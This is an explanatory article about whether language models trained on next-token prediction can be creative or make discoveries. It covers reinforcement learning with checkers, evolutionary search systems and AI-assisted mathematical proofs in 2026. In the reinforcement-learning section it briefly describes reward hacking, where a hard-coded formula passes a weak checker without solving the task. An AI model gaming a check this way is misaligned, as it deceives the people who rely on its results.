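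People who work with the same few models may start to resemble one another too. Skobelev and colleagues cite three studies from 2024:

- Help from a model raised the ratings of individual short stories but made the stories more alike.
- People who wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, produced less varied content.
- Users of ChatGPT had more ideas, and more detailed ones, than users of another creativity tool, but their ideas differed less from one user to the next.

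These findings are compatible because the same suggestion can improve every story that uses it and still make the stories less varied as a group. Each writer sees only their own story, so no writer notices the loss. The studies used older models, and they don't show whether people's work also becomes more alike when they work without a model.

### What next-token training contributes

Log loss does not by itself favour sameness, because it rises sharply when a model leaves out things that people write. Skobelev and colleagues make this more precise with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

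$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2$$

For the diarist's three entries about rain and snow, it is 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.5², or 42%. For a model that always writes "Snow fell" it is 100%. If *p* is the distribution of human answers and *q* the model's, the researchers prove that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the loss that training can remove. If *D* is 0.01, the model's collision probability is within 10 percentage points of the human one. The guarantee is weak for long texts, because *D* adds up over the tokens. An excess loss of 0.001 per token gives a *D* of 1 over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then allows any difference between the two probabilities. A version of the theorem that counts similar answers as partial matches has the same limitation.

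Experiments suggest that the principle holds more widely than the bound. Skobelev and colleagues further trained four small assistant models from Google and Alibaba, using ordinary log loss, on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as the respondents. With enough human answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and the same training moved the models towards the human level whether they started above or below it.

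Next-token training thus pulls the variety of a model's output towards that of the text it learns from, and the model learns human clichés too. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so even a perfect base model would often make the comparison. Prediction may also partly explain why different models produce similar outputs. If developers train on largely overlapping text, their models will approach much the same distribution, and asking a second model will be more like sampling the first again than asking a second author. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention another possibility, that some models learned from text written by other models.

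Next-token prediction is a less convincing explanation when a model tells the same coffee joke five times in a row, because people tell different coffee jokes. Repetition beyond the human rate seems to come mainly from choices developers make after pretraining: which answers the model is trained to imitate, how strongly training follows raters' preferences, and how strongly the sampling settings favor likely tokens. How much each choice contributes is unknown, because measuring it requires human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

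## Training on results and searching with a checker

Varied answers are most useful when someone can tell which are good. For example, a program can check a spreadsheet formula by running it. Developers use checks like this to train models further, based on whether their answers pass, and to help trained models find an answer by testing many candidates.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at spreadsheet formulas. The training program gives the model a sheet, asks for the North region's total for March, and samples eight answers. A checker runs each formula and gives it a reward of 1 if it returns the known total and 0 if it doesn't. In one common method, the program then subtracts the group's average reward from the reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of each answer:

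$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

If two of the eight formulas are right, the average is 0.25, so *A* is 0.75 for each right formula and −0.25 for each wrong one. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. The adjustment affects every token of an answer, including any reasoning the model wrote before the formula. The next round uses a different sheet.

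Over many rounds, this raises the average reward for a request *x*:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, *J* is the probability that a sampled answer works. The objective does not refer to human text. A formula that returns the right total gets the full reward even if no office worker would think of it, and a common mistake gets none. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so pretraining keeps some influence. Even so, the sceptic's first premise, that developers train the model only to predict the next token, is false for models trained this way.

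Such training can also reward the wrong thing. If the right total is 4,150, the formula `=4150` earns the full reward, although it will be wrong as soon as someone changes an amount. A better checker would change the amounts and run the formula again.

The method also needs some successes to start from. If all eight answers fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that round. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of solving it in eight attempts.

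### New abilities or more reliable ones

Because training can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes, researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

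$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Take a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Afterwards it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and the harder one never. Its average scores are:

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

A user who asks once is much better off with the trained model. But the trained model can no longer find a solution that the earlier model could find with enough attempts.

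Yang Yue and colleagues reported real cases of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They also gave a smaller pair of models 1,024 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions that the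 base model could already produce.

A high score over many attempts can include lucky guesses. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In a 2025 paper, Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning to be correct. By that measure, a trained model outscored its base model at every number of attempts on recent competition problems. Guessing can't fully explain the base models' scores, though, because Yue and colleagues read some of these models' answers to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in them.

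*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, tested whether the earlier training had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some of the puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, success over many attempts barely changed or even fell. The starting model had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do with a base model alone.

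A later experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues suggests how a new ability could develop from old ones. They taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve some problems that combined more than two. It did not gain this ability when it was rewarded only on single operations, or when it was trained to imitate correct solutions to the combined problems.

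Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the 20-step problem about 12% of the time. One could call this greater reliability, since the base model already gave the solution some probability, but people would be unlikely ever to see it solve the problem.

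### Propose, check, keep and vary

A program can also use a checker without changing the model's parameters. It prompts the model for candidates, checks them, keeps the best and prompts the model for variations on those. A working proposal that appears once in 10,000 attempts is almost useless to someone who asks once, but a program that makes 50,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of finding it.

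Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, was an early success of this method with a language model. One problem it worked on resembles the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that form a matching "set". The largest collection of the game's 81 cards without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same question in higher dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 "cards", and the largest collection known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch had a language model repeatedly rewrite a short function that ranked the cards, while a checker built a collection from each ranking and counted its members. One function produced a valid collection of 512.

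AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method from short functions to whole programs. A person supplies a starting program and a checker that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It selects earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
3. The checker runs the changed program and scores it.
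4. The database keeps promising programs, including some that differ from the current best, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4-by-4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Applying it repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices increases the saving. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. A checker can confirm such a method by expanding the algebra, without relying on the model.

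The researchers also gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. In tests on two problems, performance fell when they either removed the evolutionary search or used only a smaller language model, so both the model's proposals and the selection among them contributed. Random edits would break most programs, but a model trained on a lot of code makes edits that usually leave the program able to run and sometimes make sense.

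Liu notes that systems like AlphaEvolve work best when the goal is a number that a program can compute. Many research questions require a proof instead, and a half-finished proof has no obvious score. Liu's own tool, Rethlas, has one copy of a model write a proof and another copy referee it. The second copy sees only the proof and its references, so the first copy's reasoning can't influence it. The first copy revises the proof until the second finds no errors or gaps. On one question in algebra, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 produced a correct one in 44 minutes. In another case, Rethlas found a counterexample in about five hours, while a model alone gave an incomplete answer. Liu selected these cases to present the tool, so they don't show how often it works.

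A model that referees proofs can also miss mistakes. Liu reports that three leading systems reviewed a number theory proof for 12 rounds without finding an error, but a tool built for refereeing then found one.

### Mathematics in 2026

Proof assistants such as Lean provide the strongest check on a proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can test every step. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests each step against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others.

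Early in 2026, language models mainly solved minor problems. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the many problems left by Paul Erdős, and a second AI system checked them in Lean. Liu describes these problems as "low-hanging fruit". One supposedly open problem had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test, so a valid proof was not necessarily a new result. Google DeepMind's Aletheia later studied 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones on its own.

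A more controlled test, First Proof, used ten results from the current research of 11 mathematicians. After expert review, about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model appeared correct, and most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

Some of the summer's results are easy to check even without a proof assistant. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August, three people working with Claude announced such matrices for all 12 sizes below 2,000 where none was known, including 668 by 668. There are 2<sup>446,224</sup> ways to fill a table of that size, far too many to try, but a computer can quickly check a finished table by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In July, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map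 made of polynomials can be reversed. Researchers confirmed it with the proof assistant Isabelle within a day, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians also confirmed it. Liu adds that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

Humans contributed unusually little to another result from August. Anthropic employees asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. After a first run failed, they told it to "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude improved a known bound on a related question but did not prove the hypothesis. The work took a day and a half, about 60 subagents (separate runs of the model working on parts of the task) and 31 million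 output tokens. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined it, and another employee produced a Lean version with Claude. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people must still decide whether that statement expresses the question they meant to ask. In September, OpenAI used a large swarm of agents to prove that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version of the proof has about 230,000 lines. Mathematicians disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal claim and who deserved credit. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster had described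 his own progress with Alpöge only hours earlier, and that their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, with no human authors listed, from an internal model's attempts at about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts contain 372 groups of related results, so if each group answers one problem, about one attempt in 11 led to a released result. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when released. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. Liu's refereeing tool later found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Liu lists. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett reports that he checked the formal proofs released with the manuscripts for internal consistency but did not try to understand them. The unverified manuscripts are much weaker evidence of discovery than the formal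 proofs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers, have a real part of one half, apart from some well-understood ones. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a short note in English.

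The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) says they also compared Alpöge's statement of the hypothesis with the one already in Mathlib, to rule out an easier substitute. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors.

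Alpöge contributed much more than a request to try hard. In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says he thought of combining two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler "toy" problem, and found the setting where the same approach might apply. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. For a sum of length *X*, for example, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* made of constructions called theta lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The work took about six weeks, but Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing it used. Without that figure, nobody can compare its cost with that of human research.

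Alpöge says the argument descends from one that Stepanov used to settle an analogous problem in another setting. The new proof therefore seems to be partly an example of what Boden calls combinational creativity. Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can judge.

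No human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Maynard said, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer the question. He made the remarks to *Quanta*, and they are quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but so far it doesn't explain why. That may improve quickly. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original.

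The sceptical argument allowed only copying and luck as explanations for work that looks creative. There was no accepted proof to copy, although another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been privately sharing an unfinished human-written proof. Luck may have helped with individual steps, but a long proof fails if one necessary step is wrong. The result doesn't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning, search and Alpöge each contributed, because nobody has repeated the work without one of them.

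### Sutton's argument about discovery

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, accepts that AI systems can make discoveries but denies that ordinary generative models can. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing different options, testing them and keeping those that work. Evolution and the scientific method both do this. On this view, a generative model trained only on examples produces variation but can't tell which of its new outputs are good, so a valuable one is lost unless someone notices it.

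Many deployed systems add what Sutton says is missing. Reinforcement learning evaluates a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to retain what led to the good ones. AlphaEvolve evaluates programs with a checker and keeps them in a database. Sutton agrees, and counts AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and Claude Code, which can run the programs it writes, among the systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery". His argument is therefore about models without such additions, so the Riemann proof does not count against it.

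Another of his examples is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had learned from human games and estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move. It played the move anyway because its search and self-play training indicated that the move would help it win. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the Riemann proof may be a similar moment for mathematics.

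The joke is too harsh even about models that only predict text. As the spreadsheet case shows, a base model can often write a new and correct formula without testing it first, because training has already penalised poor predictions. Sutton could reply that such a formula just applies known rules in a routine way, and for a formula this simple he would be right. His claim is more convincing for harder problems, where finding a good candidate means searching through many bad ones.

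Evaluation after training would not be necessary for discovery if a base model could solve open research problems without any selection. To test this, researchers would have to sample one answer per problem, with no reinforcement learning or checker, and count every answer instead of reporting the best. A substantial share of the answers would have to be new and correct. AlphaEvolve performed worse without evolutionary search, which suggests that evaluation is necessary.

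Sutton's argument also doesn't settle how far the successful systems can extend beyond games, code and mathematics. Poems have no automatic checker like the ones for proofs, and human raters may prefer familiar work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could still struggle to plan a wedding even after solving the hardest mathematical problems.

### Zahavy's argument about new axioms

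Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* concerns a kind of discovery for which there may be no way to recognise success. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he takes his framework from a letter by Einstein. In the letter, scientists start from experience, leap by intuition to axioms, and deduce consequences they can test. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he doubts it could have come up with them.

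Zahavy distinguishes two kinds of abduction, the step from facts to an explanation. The first is choosing among existing explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a known disease, and he accepts that language models can do this. The second, "manipulative" abduction, is inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

His argument rests partly on how models learn. Training needs an error to reduce, but before general relativity, Newton's theory matched nearly every observation. The main exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a system built to reduce errors would also have added a planet instead of rethinking space and time. He thinks Einstein succeeded because he could imagine physical experience, such as a person in free fall who no longer feels any weight. A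 language model has no such experience, so Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which an AI system can act and see what happens, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift.

The historical example is less clear than it seems, because a theory can conflict with another theory as well as with observations. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, while Einstein's special relativity of 1905 allows no influence to travel faster than light. Physicists could see this conflict without new data, and a system could search for such contradictions too. Finding one would give the search a goal, though it would not supply the new theory.

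A body is also probably unnecessary. Einstein explained the falling observer in words, and people who have never been in free fall can follow his explanation. The transformers trained on taxi routes formed an internal map from sequences of turns, though often a flawed one, so text might also teach a model something about physical situations. A language model that can write and run code can also build simple simulations and experiment with them. If this were enough for a leap, Zahavy would be wrong that language models must lack feedback, though right that it matters.

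The Riemann proof is weak evidence against Zahavy's claim. It shows that a person and a model can reach a result very far from known ideas without a score that improves at every step. But the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, so it is an extraordinary deduction from existing assumptions, and Alpöge chose the direction. A better test would be whether a text-trained system can propose a new physical principle without a human hint, while the accepted theory still fits the data. If later experiments confirmed the principle, Zahavy's claim would be false.

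## What a training objective tells us about capability

Zahavy, Sutton and Cropley all reason from the way developers train a language model to something it can't do. Yudkowsky reasons the other way, from the difficulty of predicting text to the abilities a perfect predictor would need. Other researchers use the training objective to predict which mistakes a model will make. These are three different inferences from similar facts about training:

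- *It can't.* The model lacks some ability, such as having new ideas.
- *It must.* The model has some ability, such as reasoning about physics, because good prediction requires it.
- *It tends to fail here.* The model makes more mistakes on some tasks than on others.

None of these conclusions follows from the objective alone. At least six other things affect what a system can do, and each can change while the pretraining objective stays the same:

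| Factor | Same pretraining objective, different ability |
|---|---|
| Training data | The taxi model trained on random walks coped with detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes. |
| Network | A trigram model and a transformer can both minimise log loss, but only the transformer can use a word from the start of a long request. |
| Success of training | The network for modular addition could add unseen pairs only late in its training run. |
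| Post-training | Two assistants built on one base model can differ in how often they are right and how much their answers vary. |
| Computation at use | A transformer can solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps. |
| Tools | A model that can run code can test a formula before giving it to the user. |

Showing that a system can't do something requires ruling out all six factors as sources of the ability, while showing that it must be able to do something requires evidence that training succeeded on the relevant part of the data. Predicting where a model will fail takes less evidence, because it compares two tasks for one system, and most of these factors are then the same for both tasks.

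### Whether a next-token predictor can do more than predict

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues that the phrase "next-token predictor" names the process that shaped a model, and that people mistake it for a description of the model's computation. He compares people and language models at four levels:

| Level | People | Language models |
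|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which design models for profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world and methods such as carrying the one | Probably also a model of the world and methods for using it |
| Physical detail | Patterns of activity in brain cells | Patterns of activation in the network |

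Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for reproduction, but a person adding three and three isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. Alexander gives an example from language models. Claude predicts line breaks by comparing curves that represent character counts. Log loss rewarded correct line breaks during training, but its formula doesn't specify curves.

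Alexander admits that the comparison between reproduction and next-token prediction is slightly off, because his own table matches evolution with AI companies and next-token prediction with the brain's prediction of sensations. He uses the looser comparison because more people accept that evolution shaped them than that their brains learn by prediction. He also acknowledges that brains and models use different algorithms and that some of the differences may matter.

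The stricter version depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. The theory is influential, but neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's activity it explains. People also learn from rewards and from acting on the world. If predictive coding is wrong or covers only part of human learning, Alexander can't say that people are next-token predictors in the same sense as language models. The comparison with evolution doesn't depend on the theory.

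In evolution, selection for reproduction produced mathematicians as well as jellyfish and oak trees. So a simple objective can lead to a system that does mathematics, but we can't tell from the objective whether a particular animal or model does, so we have to examine it directly.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the same comparison against what they call "Justaism", the habit of dismissing language models as "just" something simple without saying what ability they lack. They write that by that reasoning, people are "just next-child producers". They concede that evolution may have had advantages, since our ancestors' surroundings were perhaps richer than online text and competition for resources may have favoured thought in a way that prediction doesn't. But people with aims wrote most of the training texts, so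 a model that represents those aims can predict the texts better.

They conclude only that the training objective doesn't make it self-evident that a model lacks thought. They exempt sceptics who report specific failures or who argue in detail that a system can't get meaning from the form of texts alone, as Bender and Koller do with their octopus thought experiment.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the faulty step in "just" arguments the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in simpler terms, such as statistics or next-token prediction, and concludes that it can't have some ability. In the same way, someone could describe a piano as hammers hitting strings and conclude that it can't produce harmony. That argument would hold only with evidence that no arrangement of hammers and strings can produce harmony.

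A few arguments about language models come with such evidence, including Cao and Vempala's proof about prime factors and Merrill and Sabharwal's results on transformers that write no intermediate steps. These proofs rely on the order in which the model writes, the network and the available computation, so they would hold for a model trained on any other objective.

No comparable proof supports the claim that language models can't be creative. Cropley's ceiling on creativity would apply equally to novelists. Sutton's argument is better supported because he names the missing process, evaluation.

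### Training that changes a system's function

Developers now continue training models long after pretraining ends, so "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description even of how an assistant was trained. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares this further training with the history of two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have changed the basic formula for that purpose, so the paper still classifies it as a water displacer. The paper likens language models to Play-Doh, because developers adjust them to answer questions and give advice.

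This reasonably describes what the systems are for, but their abilities don't depend on their purpose. WD-40 loosens a stiff bolt whatever its makers intended. Likewise, a base model may write a working spreadsheet formula before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

The word "predictor" also fits less well after reinforcement learning. Suppose 20% of people would answer a request with a certain formula, and training on results raises the model's probability for that formula to 90% because it works. The model is now better at choosing what to write, but 90% is a wrong forecast of what people would write. The model still draws one token at a time from a next-token distribution, but that distribution no longer estimates how existing texts continue.

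Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also compare two hypothetical models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. They argue that since both predict tokens, next-token prediction can't explain why the first is good at questions about 1970s pitchers and bad at questions about whisking eggs. To explain that, we need to know what each model has learned about how words and sentences relate.

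A focus on tokens alone has been compared to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. Some genes spread by copying themselves even though this damages the genome they belong to. Biologists have to follow selection on both the gene and the whole genome to understand such cases. The analogy is a good reason to study what a model has learned as well as how it writes, but it doesn't show that the model has learned more than routine patterns.

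### What the sceptic's description gets right

Calling a language model a next-token predictor can leave out a great deal and still be a useful warning against reading too much into its fluency. A person's fluent explanation is fairly good evidence of ability, because few people can write one without some grasp of the subject. A model's fluency is weaker evidence, because pretraining directly rewards the model for predicting fluent text.

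Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose 95% of people who understand a formula can explain it fluently, and 10% of those who don't understand it can do so too. If you begin with even odds that someone understands it, a fluent explanation raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.10}\approx 90\%$$

Suppose a model that handles such formulas correctly writes a fluent explanation 95% of the time, and a model that doesn't still writes one 80% of the time. A fluent explanation then raises the probability that the model handles them correctly only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. A reader who knows the training objective is therefore right to be more cautious. A formula that returns the correct total on ten new sheets would be much better evidence, since fluency doesn't help a model get those totals right.

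*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a fact about training defeats a claim about a model's mind. The training explanation must conflict with the claim and be the better explanation. Both conditions are plausibly met when a model reports a conscious experience, because its training texts are full of people describing their experiences, which could fully explain the report. But when a model completes "2 + 2 =", there is no conflict, because predicting that token is an arithmetic task. The model might have memorised the answer or learned to add, and next-token training is compatible with either.

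If a language model writes a poem and adds a note saying that it struggled over it for days, the note doesn't need a special explanation, because many authors have written such notes. Readers can judge the poem itself without believing the note.

Failures on altered questions are also good evidence for the sceptic. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models often gave this answer even when the riddle was rewritten so that the mother died instead. This mistake suggests the models matched the altered riddle to the familiar one.

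People make mistakes similar to those of language models. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from isolated failures that an ability is absent. They also point out that a model may fail for reasons other than poor reasoning. For example, counting the letter r in "strawberry" is hard for a system that receives tokens instead of letters.

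Excuses for a model's failures need testing too. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that were each a single token, so it had information about the letters in its tokens. Receiving text as tokens may make counting letters harder, but missing information about spelling can't fully explain mistakes in counting them.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro proposes a way to tell a testable doubt from a fixed one. Sceptics should describe in advance a test that someone could run, and that a system would have to pass before they stopped calling its work mimicry. They should also accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Gilestro addresses sceptics, but enthusiasts who explain away every failure should likewise say which failure would change their minds.

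### Whether a demanding objective produces the ability

Abilities such as arithmetic, logic and knowledge of physics make many pieces of text easier to predict, so training rewards these abilities. The argument that models are predictors rather than imitators is right on this point, but rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that the model acquires it.

A training objective can reward an ability that the model never learns. For example, when a text prints a very large number before its prime factors, a model would lower its log loss by predicting the factors, but training cannot produce that ability if no efficient factoring method exists. Even when a network could learn an ability, training may fail because there are too few examples, the network is too small, or an easier shortcut works nearly as well.

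Inferring abilities from the problems a system has to solve is more reliable for animals than for language models. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this kind of inference with two birds. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. A nutcracker that couldn't find its seeds might starve, so the species' survival is evidence that it can find them. A language model's training has no such threshold, and usually ends when the developers have used their planned computing time, whether or not the model has learned any given skill.

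A low average loss doesn't show whether a model can answer physics questions, because the average weights every token equally. If physics answers make up one token in 10,000, reducing the loss on each of those tokens by 3 bits lowers the average by only 0.0003 bits per token. Another model could get the same reduction by predicting commas slightly better.

To support the claim that a model must have an ability, researchers need evidence of how well it predicts the tokens that depend on that ability. They could measure its loss on physics answers in texts it wasn't trained on, and check that no shortcut explains the result, for example by changing the quantities in the questions. These tests measure the ability directly, so the training objective serves mainly as a reason to look for it.

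### Where mistakes are more likely

McCoy, who had earlier led the RAVEN study of copying, and four colleagues asked which tasks would be hard for a system trained to predict the next word. They expected language models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, and worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with a single right answer, where probability should not matter.

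Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it requires no judgement. But a model that is at all unsure of the decoding has to weigh possible answers, and Bayes' rule describes how an ideal predictor would do this:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{cipher})\;\propto\;P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely that answer is as ordinary text. Suppose the correct sentence fits the letters 100 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as likely in ordinary text. The predictor will then give the wrong sentence 10 times the probability of the correct one. If its decoding improves until the correct sentence fits 100,000 times as well, it will give the correct sentence 100 times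 the probability of the wrong one. With perfect decoding, a wrong sentence would have zero probability, however natural it sounded. The researchers claim only that a language model's errors should follow this pattern, not that the model carries out the calculation.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from June 2023, on eleven tasks. For several of the tasks they took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of that set to make a third. They set the temperature to 0, so random sampling can't be blamed for the errors. GPT-4's accuracy changed in the expected direction:

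| Task | Comparison | Likelier case | Less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Probability of the original sentence | 21% | 11% |

The individual mistakes also fit the explanation. With the common shift of 13 places, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common online, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that people write more often.

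These results explain some errors but don't set a limit on ability. The researchers predict which tasks will be harder and explicitly don't claim that any are impossible. They mostly used simple prompts, and they note that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy a lot. They also left post-training out of their analysis, although it had helped shape both models.

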